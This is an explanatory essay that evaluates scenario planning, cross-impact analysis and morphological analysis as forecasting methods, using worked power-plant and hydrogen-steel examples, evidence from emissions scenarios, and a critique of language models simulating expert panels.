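Scenario planners mostly aim to improve plans rather than probability estimates. In experiments, people who work through several scenarios tend to shift towards plans that are more flexible or that hold up in more of the possible futures. It is much less clear whether their organisations do better as a result. Published sets of scenarios have often included something close to what later happened, but this is almost inevitable if a set is broad enough.

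### Two uncertainties, four worlds

In *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, Frith and Tapinos (2020) compared nine versions of scenario planning and found four common phases: preparing the project, studying the organisation's surroundings, writing the scenarios and using them. In the version the consultant Peter Schwartz popularised, a team starts with a decision it has to make. It lists the forces that could affect the result and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. Two forces that rank high on both become the axes of a grid, and the team writes a story for each of the four corners. It then works out what each story would mean for the decision and picks early signs that would show which way events are heading.

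Suppose an electricity company must build either a large gas-fired plant or a small one on a site with room to expand. Its planners decide that demand growth and the price of carbon emissions matter most. The table shows made-up lifetime profits, in millions of dollars.

| World | Large plant | Small plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fast demand growth, low carbon price | 120 | 50 |
| Fast demand growth, high carbon price | 50 | 30 |
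| Slow demand growth, low carbon price | 10 | 20 |
| Slow demand growth, high carbon price | −60 | 10 |

The small plant makes money in all four worlds, so planners would call it the robust choice. Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, describe scenarios used this way as wind tunnels for strategies. Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, proposes building scenarios around the weaknesses of a proposed policy. Here, that would mean starting with the large plant and asking what would make it lose money.

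The company didn't have to predict which world will come about, which planners see as the method's main advantage. But the better choice still depends on the odds. If the four worlds are equally likely, the large plant earns slightly more on average (30 against 27.5). If the last world has a 40% chance and the others 20% each, the small plant earns 24 on average and the large one only 12. A company that couldn't survive a loss of 60 might sensibly build the small plant in either case. One that could survive it would be giving up possible earnings for safety without knowing whether the trade was worthwhile.

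Planners are right that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) uses classic examples from fisheries management to show that choosing the model with the best forecasting scores can lead to worse results in practice. Researchers have used workshops, laboratory experiments and company accounts to study whether scenarios improve plans.

### Experts judging thirty-year investments

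Phadnis and colleagues ran their workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding what to build over the next thirty years. A few days beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned each expert one of three or four scenarios, while balancing the mix of shippers, carriers and officials. In the morning, the experts met others with the same scenario. They divided 100 points among the proposed investments by how useful each would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. In the afternoon, all the groups compared results and looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none.

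The experts' average confidence barely changed, but most of their judgments did, and the changes tended to follow the scenario. At the port, 62 of the judgments that changed after the morning session were about investments the group had found useful in its scenario, and 39 of these became more favourable. Another 70 were about investments the group had found wasteful, and 48 of these became less favourable.

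This shows that scenarios influence experts, but not whether the influence improves their judgments. The questionnaire asked about the next thirty years, not about the scenario, and the experts had no reason to think their scenario was more likely than the others. An expert who thought better of a railway because of a randomly assigned scenario probably gave that scenario too much weight. The afternoon session may have partly corrected this by presenting the other scenarios.

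The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Before and after the workshop, 27 experts recommended one of four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money without yet choosing projects. The least flexible option's share of the recommendations fell from 65% to 50%. The second most flexible option's share rose from 12% to 23%, and the most flexible option's from 7% to 11%.

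That is a substantial shift among the kind of people who make such decisions. But the workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice. A day of talking to colleagues without scenarios might have had the same effect. The questionnaire also stated that the options differed in flexibility, which could have hinted at the answer the researchers were interested in. Flexibility has drawbacks too, as the small plant does in the example, so a shift towards it improves a plan only if the agency had been too ready to commit.

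### Laboratory experiments

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. They measured the framing bias, which leads people to choose differently when the same facts appear as losses instead of gains. Scenario planning reduced the bias and had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools. The first result is more convincing because, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students reported the quality of their own decisions. People are poor judges of this. The students in Goodwin and colleagues' study rated scenarios as useful even though the scenarios had made their forecasts worse.

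A fairer test would compare scenarios with forecasts, which many organisations would otherwise rely on. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the uncertainties as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options similarly, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of uncertainty. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

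This directly supports what scenario planners say their method does. Whether such caution is an improvement depends on how likely the worst cases are, as with the two power plants. It makes sense for a fishery, which can collapse and take decades to recover, but it could be expensive for a company that can absorb a few failed products.

Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business simulation with a winning strategy, so they did not need ratings. Players began with a strategy that worked for a while, then had to change it to succeed. Those who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. But the game rewarded switching, and if the old strategy had remained the best, the same exercise might have led players to abandon it.

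The exercise helped less when players had done very well with their old strategy. Similarly, after the first scenario in the transport workshop at the port, experts changed only 37% of the judgments they had been certain of, compared with 71% of all judgments. If this holds in companies, scenarios will have the least effect on the successful, confident managers whom planners most want to reach.

### Do companies that plan this way earn more?

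Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that firms using scenario planning had faster growth, higher returns on capital and higher profits. Phadnis and colleagues object that success could instead lead firms to use scenario planning, since a strong firm can more easily afford a planning department.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring planning first and results later. In autumn 2008 they asked managers at large European firms how their companies looked for, interpreted and acted on changes in the market. They judged each firm's needs by how complex and changeable its environment was, and called a firm "vigilant" if its methods matched those needs. Seven years later they looked up the firms' results. Vigilant firms had an average profitability of 16%, compared with an average of 12%. They made up 63%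 of the firms that did best in their industries and 24% of those that did worst.

Rohrbeck and Kum also checked whether the vigilant firms had already been ahead in 2008. They found that the best performers that year were, on average, less well prepared than the worst. This is evidence against the simplest form of reverse causation, in which rich firms buy foresight. But it also makes it less impressive that 40% of vigilant firms moved up to a higher performance group by 2015 and only one moved down, because firms that start near the bottom have more room to rise than to fall.

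The study also has too few firms to support strong conclusions. Of the 467 firms that Rohrbeck and Kum invited, 83 gave usable answers. Profit figures existed for 70 of these and stock-market values for 42. They treated any difference above 15% as significant instead of using a statistical test. If a fifth of the 42 listed firms counted as top performers, there would be about eight, and two of them would be enough to create a difference that large.

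Even if the advantage is real, scenarios may not be the cause. Scenario analysis was one of many practices in the survey, which also covered technology scouting, company culture and setting up new ventures. A firm with hardly any foresight could also count as vigilant if its market was simple and stable, and such a market may itself raise profits. Firms with more foresight than they needed were about as unprofitable as firms with slightly too little. The study is therefore not evidence that adding scenario workshops would raise a company's profits.

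### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

The best-known argument for scenarios is a single case. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's planning team at Shell showed managers a future in which the oil-producing countries limited supply and prices jumped. After war broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers cut output and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Shell's managers had already considered what they would do, and by Wack's account the company adapted faster than its rivals. The story made scenario planning famous, and by 1981, according to a survey that Phadnis and colleagues cite, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used it.

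The Shell case shows that a scenario exercise can present senior managers with an unwelcome possibility before it happens. It is much weaker evidence that the exercise made Shell more successful. Nobody knows how Shell would have responded without it, and Shell differed from its rivals in many ways besides its planning. Most of the story also comes from people who worked on the scenarios.

People could also see the danger without scenarios. James Akins, an American diplomat, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973 warning that an oil crisis was coming. Perhaps Wack's real achievement was getting managers to take the possibility seriously. That would be valuable, but a persuasive report from an expert might have done the same.

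Other success stories have the same weakness. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they could not depend on Enron for growth, so they reduced their reliance on it, and the credit union survived Enron's collapse in 2001. Managers who prepared for a collapse that never came would have had no such success to report. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such accounts "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" and recommends studying failures as well.

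*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with an unsuccessful one. It suggests that interviewing managers beforehand can help show whether an organisation will be receptive. This is useful to a consultant, but it makes success stories harder to interpret. If scenarios work mainly where managers are already willing to change, some of those organisations would have changed anyway.

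### Emissions scenarios and actual emissions

It is easier to check whether scenarios covered what happened than whether they led to better decisions, and climate research has the most useful examples. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has drawn on four generations of emissions scenarios since 1990. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) compared these scenarios with the record up to 2018. In each generation, actual carbon dioxide emissions were close to the medium scenarios. The scenarios matched the record less closely for the supply of renewable and nuclear energy.

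For the oldest set, this is good coverage over almost thirty years, but regional errors partly cancelled out in the global total. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues found in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range* (2020) that emissions from the mostly rich OECD countries were on the low side of the scenario ranges, while those from other countries were nearer the middle or the high end.

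In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used a stricter test, checking where the outcome fell among all the baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy or at least no new policy. From 2005 to 2017, emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines behind the IPCC's fifth assessment and 73% of those for its sixth. The main reason was that income per person grew more slowly than the scenarios had assumed, and climate policy explains little of the gap. The range of the newer baselines included the actual growth in emissions, but every one of them overestimated growth in income per person, a main cause of emissions, in every region.

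A set of scenarios can also look biased in opposite directions at different times. In 2007, researchers argued that emissions were growing faster than in most of the scenarios with heavy fossil fuel use. Growth then slowed, and by 2020 critics said the scenarios were too high. A few years of data are a weak test of a scenario that runs to 2100.

A wide range of scenarios can include some that stop being plausible. In 2026, the scientists designing the next set judged that the emissions in the highest scenario, RCP8.5, "have become implausible", as Eos reported in *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives three reasons: emissions had followed a middle path, renewable energy had become cheaper and spread faster than expected, and governments had adopted some climate policies. The highest scenario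 in the new set has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5, according to Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate will respond.

Including an extreme scenario was reasonable, since engineers and governments need to know about bad cases, but the way people used it could mislead. Burgess and colleagues note that researchers often contrasted a high scenario with a low one, which could suggest that the world was heading towards the high one. The set had no probabilities to correct that impression. When the scientists dropped RCP8.5, President Trump announced that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong, as Hausfather, Peters and Forster recount in *On the death of RCP8.5*.

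### The Limits to Growth and Global Trends

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution up to 2100. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how people behaved, growth ended in collapse during the twenty-first century. In 2008, Graham Turner compared three of the runs with thirty years of data and found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and four runs. Two runs fitted best. One assumed larger natural resources and ends in collapse, and the other assumed rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline.

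Data that fit both of these runs can't show whether a collapse is coming. The runs predict much the same thing for decades and separate clearly only from about 2020, and most of the agreement comes from before then. A simple trend line would also have fitted the growth up to 2000. Data from the coming decades will be a much better test.

The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* reports, which began in 1997, look about fifteen to twenty years ahead and usually include several scenarios. Before the 2012 edition, the council asked outside reviewers to assess the first four reports. The reviewers thought the reports had generally been right about the direction of change, such as China's rise, but had underestimated its speed. They also wanted more attention to crises and sudden breaks. Their review was qualitative, so they gave no success rate to compare with the figures for emissions.

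The 2008 edition described a new and highly contagious respiratory disease that might start in China or South-East Asia and spread around the world before 2025, which fits Covid-19 well. But the warning was in a separate box rather than one of the main scenarios, many health experts were saying the same thing, and the long report contained many other warnings that have been forgotten. The warning also did not ensure that officials prepared, as the United States was still short of masks and tests in early 2020.

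### How to test coverage fairly

The usual grid of four worlds makes some coverage automatic. In the power-plant example, demand will grow either fast or slowly and the carbon price will be either high or low, so the world must end up in or near one of the four corners. But the axes can be badly chosen. If cheap batteries made gas plants unprofitable, one of the four worlds might still match the outcome on demand and carbon prices while missing the only thing that mattered to the company. A fair test is therefore whether the scenarios included whatever decided the plan's success.

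For quantities, a score can penalise ranges that are too wide as well as ranges that miss. Suppose the writers say that a range from *l* to *u* has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. Statisticians can then use the interval score, where lower is better:

score = (*u* − *l*) + 20 × (distance from the true figure to the range, or 0 if it is inside).

If a country's emissions turn out to be 40 million tonnes, ranges of 20 to 80 and 35 to 50 both contain the right answer, but the first scores 60 and the second 15, where lower is better. A range of 42 to 46 misses by 2 and scores 44, which is 4 for its width plus a penalty of 40 for the miss. That is still better than the widest range. The scenario writers would have to state one probability for the whole range, but none for the individual scenarios.

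Stories need a different safeguard, because a reader who knows what happened can find a resemblance in almost anything. Judges could compare each set of scenarios with several accounts of the period, one true and the rest invented but believable, without knowing which was true. This would be hard to arrange for famous events, but possible for the details of an industry or technology that the judges didn't know well. If a set matched the invented accounts as closely as the true one, we could conclude only that it was broad. The judges could rate unaided experts' lists in the same way to provide a baseline.

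## What does cross-impact analysis do, and has it improved any forecast?

Cross-impact analysis can expose contradictions in a set of forecasts, and one version can narrow millions of combinations of developments to those that are internally consistent. But no published trial appears to have tested whether its forecasts are more accurate than the same experts' unaided judgment. Its supporters rely instead on arithmetic, demonstrations and a check of some well-known climate scenarios.

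Cross-impact analysis considers how developments change each other's likelihood. For example, a high carbon price makes some technologies more likely and others less likely, and those technologies may affect whether the carbon price survives. Delphi and scenario planning can overlook these effects, because Delphi panels usually estimate the date of each development separately, and planners who draw a two-by-two grid assume that all four combinations are possible.

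### From a list of events to revised probabilities

Gordon and his colleague Hayward turned the idea behind the *Future* card game into a computer program in 1968. As Gordon describes it, each event's effect on each of the others was scored from −10 to +10. The program took the events in random order, decided by chance whether each happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the events it affected. One pass through the list produced one imaginary future. After many passes, the share of futures in which an event happened became its revised probability.

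In later versions, experts instead estimate the probability of one event if another happens, and they do this for every pair in both directions. With *n* events that takes *n*(*n* − 1) judgments, which is 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty.

The program usually works with odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In Gordon's example, an event's probability rises from 25% to 60% if another event happens. The odds go from 0.33 to 1.5, so the program multiplies them by 4.5 whenever the other event happens. Working with odds keeps every probability below 100%, however many events raise it.

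Suppose experts give a 60% chance that a country will have a high carbon price by 2040 (event A), and a 30% chance that it will have a large steelworks running on hydrogen instead of coal (event B). They also say that B would have a 60% chance if A happened, and that B has no effect on A. How the simulation uses these figures depends on what the experts meant by 30%.

In the original form of the method, each initial probability assumes that the other events have not happened. The steelworks then has a 30% chance without a high carbon price and 60% with one. If the carbon price is always settled first, the overall chance of the steelworks is

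0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48.

But the program takes events in random order, so in half of its futures it decides on the steelworks first, using the 30%. Its revised probability is the average of 48% and 30%, which is 39%. The nine-point drop from 48% comes entirely from an assumption about timing that the experts never made.

In the version Gordon calls more elegant, the experts have already allowed for the carbon price when they say 30%. If their answers about how events are linked are coherent, the simulation should return roughly the probabilities they started with, so it adds little to their forecasts. It is then mainly useful for checking their answers and exploring changes. For example, an analyst could raise the probability of one event to represent a research programme, and see how the probabilities of the others change.

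### Checking for contradictions

If the 30% already allows for the carbon price, the steel experts have contradicted themselves. By their estimates, 60 out of 100 imaginary futures have a high carbon price, and 60% of those, or 36, also have the steelworks. But they also said that only 30 of the 100 have the steelworks. The chance of the steelworks given a high carbon price can't be more than 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

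There can also be a lower limit. Gordon gives the example of two events with chances of 50% and 60%. Those add up to 110%, so both events must happen together in at least 10 futures out of 100. If the likelier event happens, the chance of the other is therefore at least 10/60, or 17%, and at most 50/60, or 83%. In general,

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ P(B) / P(A),

except that the lower limit is never below 0 and the upper limit never above 1.

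When an answer falls outside the limits, Gordon lets the experts decide which of their judgments was wrong. He considers what they learn from this one of the method's main benefits. That is plausible, since Tetlock's experts gave probabilities for Canada's possible futures that added up to 158%, an error such a check could have exposed.

But a set of answers can pass this check and still be contradictory. Gordon illustrates the method with a table of four events, and every entry in it lies within the limits. Event 1 has a 25% chance and event 2 has a 40% chance. If event 2 happens, event 1 rises to 60%, so both happen in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of futures. If event 1 happens, event 2 rises to 50%, so both happen in 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5% of futures. These two results should be equal because each is the probability that both events happen, so at least one of the judgments must be wrong.

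The entries for events 1 and 3 in the same table are odder still, because they can't both be true as ordinary probabilities. Event 1 makes event 3 more likely (85% instead of 75%), but event 3 makes event 1 less likely (15% instead of 25%). If rain is more common on days with thunder, for example, then thunder must be more common on days with rain.

They could both be true as statements about causes. An outbreak of disease makes a vaccination campaign more likely, and a vaccination campaign makes an outbreak less likely. Experts asked what would happen "if this event occurs" may well be thinking about causes. The limits above don't apply to these answers, and the order of events becomes crucial, because a campaign can only prevent outbreaks that come after it. In 1994, some 26 years after the first program, Gordon's list of open questions still included how best to ask for these probabilities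 and what to do with incoherent answers.

### Cross-impact balances

In 2001, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balances (CIB), a version of cross-impact analysis that doesn't use probabilities. His paper *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) recalls the criticism that expert judgments are a poor basis for complex calculations. CIB needs only addition, and anyone can check a single scenario with pen and paper.

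The analyst first chooses the relevant factors, called descriptors, and gives each one two or more possible states. Experts then score how strongly each state of one descriptor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores for one state's effects on all the states of another descriptor add up to zero, so that support for one counts against the others.

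The table gives made-up scores for three descriptors with two states each. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| | Strict policy | Loose policy | Cheap hydrogen | Expensive hydrogen | Hydrogen steel | Coal steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict policy** | | | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Loose policy** | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Cheap hydrogen** | +1 | −1 | | | +2 | −2 |
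| **Expensive hydrogen** | −1 | +1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| **Hydrogen steel** | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | | |
| **Coal steel** | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | | |

To test a scenario, the analyst takes the rows for its three states and adds up each column. The scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor, no other state scores higher than the one in the scenario.

The scenario with strict policy, cheap hydrogen and hydrogen steel is consistent because each of the three scores +3 and its alternative scores −3. Strict policy, for example, gets +1 from cheap hydrogen and +2 from hydrogen steel, while loose policy gets −3 in total.

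Replacing hydrogen steel with coal steel makes the scenario inconsistent. Coal steel scores −3 and hydrogen steel +3, because strict policy and cheap hydrogen both favour hydrogen steel. Strict policy also fails. It gets +1 from cheap hydrogen but −2 from coal steel (perhaps because coal-based steelmakers lobby against it), for a total of −1, while loose policy scores +1. Only cheap hydrogen passes. Apart from the original scenario, the only consistent one of the eight possible combinations is loose policy, expensive hydrogen and coal steel.

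Weimer-Jehle's example has five people, some of whom influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In both, two of the people, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion, although they influence each other only through acquaintances. Experts therefore only have to judge direct influences, and the indirect ones are calculated from those judgments.

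An analyst can also start from an inconsistent scenario and repair it step by step. The usual rule is to switch every failing descriptor to its highest-scoring state at once. Starting from strict policy, cheap hydrogen and coal steel, this rule gives loose policy, cheap hydrogen and hydrogen steel, which is also inconsistent. Two more rounds lead back to the starting scenario, and the cycle repeats. If the analyst switches only the descriptor that fails by the largest margin, steelmaking changes first and the result is the consistent scenario with hydrogen steel.

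The number of starting points that lead to a scenario shouldn't be read as its probability, because it depends partly on the analyst's choice of rule for switching descriptors. In the steel example, switching one descriptor at a time leads to each consistent scenario from four of the eight combinations, while switching everything at once leads to each only from that scenario itself. Weimer-Jehle shows that the choice of rule can change these counts but never changes which scenarios are consistent.

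### Has anyone tested its accuracy?

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested how accurately structured comparisons with past cases, Delphi and group discussion forecast the effects of events such as conflicts and epidemics. Neither that trial nor the one by Graefe and Armstrong included cross-impact analysis.

Removing contradictions should help somewhat, for a mathematical reason. The steel experts gave the steelworks a 30% chance, but their answers implied a 36% chance of both the steelworks and a high carbon price. An analyst could change both figures to 33%, which is consistent if the steelworks is built only under a high carbon price. For each possible outcome, the table shows the sum of the two forecasts' squared errors (the one-term Brier score).

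| What happens | Original: 30% and 36% | Both 33% | Both 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steelworks | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.180 |
| Steelworks, no high carbon price | 0.620 | 0.558 | 0.580 |
| Steelworks and high carbon price | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.980 |

Changing both to 33% improves the score whatever happens. Every contradictory set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that scores better in every outcome. But the improvement here is tiny in two of the three outcomes, and it depends on making the right correction. If the experts decide that the 36% was wrong and lower it to 30%, as they might under Gordon's procedure, their forecasts become coherent but score worse if both events happen.

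Coherence is also a low standard. A forecaster can meet it by giving every event on a list a 50% chance and treating the events as independent, which gives a planner no useful information.

A trial of cross-impact analysis would not be hard to arrange. Experts would state their probabilities, fill in the table of impacts and then see the revised probabilities. The organisers would score both sets once the outcomes were known. A control group would spend the same time reconsidering its answers without a table, as in RAND's almanac experiment. If the questions could be settled within a year, the trial could at least show whether the method improves short-range forecasts.

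CIB produces no probabilities to score, so it would need a test of coverage instead. Nobody seems to have published a coverage test that compares its scenarios with those that similar experts wrote without it.

### The IPCC's storylines

In the best-known application of CIB, *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) examined the emissions scenarios that the IPCC had published in 2000. Those scenarios rested on four main storylines about how the world might develop. Critics had complained that climate researchers had no adequate way to ensure that such storylines were internally consistent.

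CIB let Schweizer and Kriegler score the four storylines and a very large number of other combinations of the same assumptions. They found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented futures in which development relies heavily on carbon.

This result shows that skilled scenario writers can publish a storyline that is less internally consistent than others they left out, and that a systematic search can find the omissions. A reviewer reading the four storylines one at a time might never notice that a type was missing.

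It is much less clear that the missing scenarios would have covered what happened any better. A carbon-heavy future looked like a serious omission while emissions were growing quickly in the early 2000s, but less so once that growth slowed and renewable energy became unexpectedly cheap. This doesn't refute Schweizer and Kriegler, because they were measuring consistency, not likelihood, and the scenarios run to 2100. But a consistent scenario may still not happen. A table of influences also reflects what people believe when they fill it in, so they can't use it to foresee a fall in costs that none of them expects.

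In *Telling better stories*, a commentary on this work, Kemp-Benedict concluded that CIB should be useful for building the next round of climate scenarios, and more useful if combined with techniques that ensure the scenarios are diverse. The steel example shows one reason to add such techniques, since its two consistent scenarios are the extremes, in which everything goes one way or the other. With more descriptors the opposite can happen. An analyst may get dozens of consistent scenarios that differ in only one or two minor states, and can't use consistency alone to decide which few to keep.

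### How much depends on the scores?

Critics can fairly question what a score of +2 means, since nobody can measure it and adding scores assumes that two weak influences equal one moderate one. This problem is partly reduced in CIB because only comparisons between totals matter. Doubling every score in the table does not change the result. Weimer-Jehle proves that adding the same number to all the scores for one state's influence on the rival states of another descriptor does not change it either.

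In the steel example, even the relative sizes of the influences make no difference. Every influence pushes the descriptors to move together, so in any mixed combination two descriptors match and both push the third to change. Experts who agreed only on the direction of each influence would get the same two scenarios.

The sizes of the scores matter when influences conflict. Suppose cheap hydrogen led governments to loosen climate policy, because industry no longer seemed to need the help, and expensive hydrogen led them to tighten it. If the experts score this influence as 1, the same two scenarios are consistent, but if they score it as 3, none of the eight combinations is. Two panels that disagree only on whether one influence is weak or strong could therefore reach different results, with one finding two consistent scenarios and the other finding none.

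It therefore matters whether separate groups of experts would give similar scores, but there is hardly any published evidence on this. The closest evidence concerns a related use of these tables, in which analysts rank variables by how strongly they influence the rest. *Stability of cross impact matrices* shows with numerical examples that these rankings can change significantly, and that a stable ranking doesn't always exist. Tables with more direct influences are less likely to have this problem, so the paper advises managers whose ranking is unstable to add influences they may have left out. That is reasonable if the influences are real, but it could also encourage people to add scores until the ranking is stable, even if the scores, and therefore the ranking, are wrong.

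Analysts can at least find out which scores matter most by changing them one at a time and repeating the calculation. They can also keep scenarios that fail by only a point or two. Both precautions take little effort, and scenarios published without them deserve less trust.

### What pairs of events leave out

Both versions of the method consider developments in pairs, so no single score captures an effect that depends on several conditions at once. For example, cheap solar panels alone might do little for a country's night-time electricity, and cheap batteries alone might only store power from coal, but together they could allow the country to close its gas plants.

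The gap grows quickly as events are added. Ten events can combine in 1,024 ways, and a full description needs 1,023 probabilities, since the last follows from the requirement that they add up to 100%. A coherent table supplies only 55 independent figures: ten initial probabilities and one for each of the 45 pairs. The simulation calculates the rest on the assumption that each event multiplies the odds of another by a fixed factor, whatever else has happened.

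Defenders of the method usually argue that experts could not judge 1,023 probabilities, and that a rough account of the links is better than ignoring them. That seems right but incomplete. Analysts can also add special rules by hand, though someone has to think of each rule first. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), a CIB study of Germany's energy transition, includes a rule that fast permits do more to expand the power grid if public acceptance is also high.

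Events missing from the list are a more serious problem. Gordon warns that any influence left out at the start is excluded from the whole study. This may be the biggest weakness for long-range technology forecasts, since the Japanese surveys found that another technology had often made an expected one unnecessary. A table drawn up in 1992 could have linked worldwide ISDN to a dozen other developments without including the technologies that replaced it.

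CIB also looks for stable combinations, but the real world may not be in one. A country can have strict climate policy, cheap hydrogen and coal-fired steelworks for twenty years simply because its furnaces are not yet worn out. Ross and Ross's description of Germany in 2025 failed CIB's test for balance, so failing that test should not be the only reason to rule out a future.

### Consistency and risk

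Leaving out inconsistent scenarios can therefore be dangerous in safety work, where even a 1% chance of a reactor accident matters. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions without probabilities are a problem in risk assessment, where analysts usually want an estimate that may be too high but won't be too low. If an accident requires a combination that the experts' scores make unlikely, CIB may drop it, which treats its probability as zero.

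The same paper develops an approach that accepts several kinds of statements about probabilities and how they depend on one another. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, also propose a method that assigns probabilities to scenarios, which most cross-impact methods don't do.

So some researchers have returned to the probabilities that Weimer-Jehle wanted to avoid. Researchers need probabilities to calculate a risk or score the result, but using them may make the output look far more exact than the guesses behind it. Reporting ranges would help, as would making clear which figures came from experts and which from the calculation.

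### Tables filled in by language models

Filling in the table is the slowest part of the work, and language models can now do it much faster. Ross and Ross had a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on subjects such as policy, technology and public attitudes. They instructed the simulated experts to argue, not to agree too quickly, and to settle on one answer for each point. The panel chose 15 descriptors with three states each, which makes about 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores, more than most human panels would have the patience for. Sceptical readers can look up the reasons for any score in the transcripts, which also cover two later workshops and total more than 250,000 words.

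The panel also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross ran 10,000 simulations of the period from 2025 to 2050 instead of looking for every consistent scenario. They varied the scores at random, with larger variations where the panel was less confident. A score of +1 with the lowest confidence rating had roughly a one-in-four chance of turning negative in the first simulated period, and the spread widened for later years. They also added random shocks to see whether scenarios stayed consistent when the scores changed.

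This is a better treatment of uncertainty than a single fixed table, but it covers only some kinds of error. The shocks change each score independently, so if the model overestimates the power of climate policy, dozens of scores will be wrong in the same direction and the shocks will mostly cancel out instead of revealing the problem. The number of simulations can also make the results look more precise than they are. When half of 10,000 runs end in the same state, the statistical margin of error is about one percentage point, but that only describes how well the runs represent the model's assumptions. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their framework doesn't represent abrupt breaks in how the system works.

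The final result depended on more than the cross-impact scores. A second simulated panel, of ten interest groups, chose one pathway from a shortlist of four, under instructions to prefer those that reached net-zero emissions by 2050. In the chosen pathway, climate policy tightens in 2045 because the panel had decided that policy should change partly at random between periods, and in this run it changed then. Like the result of a single dice roll in Gordon's card game, the date is not a forecast.

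Ross and Ross present the study as a proof of concept. They say that CIB consistency doesn't guarantee a coherent story, and recommend that people check the storyline before using it for decisions. They report no comparison of the model's scores with human experts' scores, or of its scenarios with actual events, so the study shows that a language model can complete the procedure, but not that it can do it well.

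The agreement among the five simulated experts is no evidence of reliability either, because one model wrote all their parts. A better check would be to have several different models fill in the same table separately, then count how many consistent scenarios they share.

Lorenz and Fritz found few human studies they could compare with their Delphi panels of language models. The studies had to include each expert's estimates and to have appeared after the models' training data ended, since a model might otherwise repeat answers it had already seen. On a cybersecurity task from one study that qualified, the models' estimates were 51–61%, against 30–39% for the human experts. The human experts had noted that the task's record made it look harder than it was, which may explain part of the gap. Researchers could run the same comparison on cross-impact scores if human panels published each expert's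 complete table of scores instead of only the figures the group agreed on.

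## What does morphological analysis do, and has it anticipated any technology?

Morphological analysis can draw attention to designs that experts might overlook. Fritz Zwicky, who devised the method, said that it led him to a jet engine that runs under water, and he later developed one for the US Navy. But a grid of every possible combination will almost certainly include some that people later build, so a success like this doesn't show that the method can predict which combinations will be built.

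The method is simpler than cross-impact analysis. Experts don't judge how strongly one development influences another, only whether the two can exist together.

### From a grid to a shortlist

Suppose a government wants to know how its country might store electricity in 2045. Its analysts choose five dimensions and give each one three values.

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Medium | Batteries, water pumped uphill, hydrogen |
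| Storage time | Hours, days, months |
| Site | Building, industrial site, mountain valley |
| Owner | Household, company, state |
| Purpose | Backup, daily balancing, seasonal balancing |

Taking one value from each of the five rows gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. The analysts can judge pairs of values instead of examining every combination, because if two values can't exist together, every combination that contains both is impossible. The five rows can be paired in ten ways, and each pairing has nine pairs of values, which makes 90 judgments. Each pair of values appears in 27 combinations, so excluding one pair removes a ninth of the 243.

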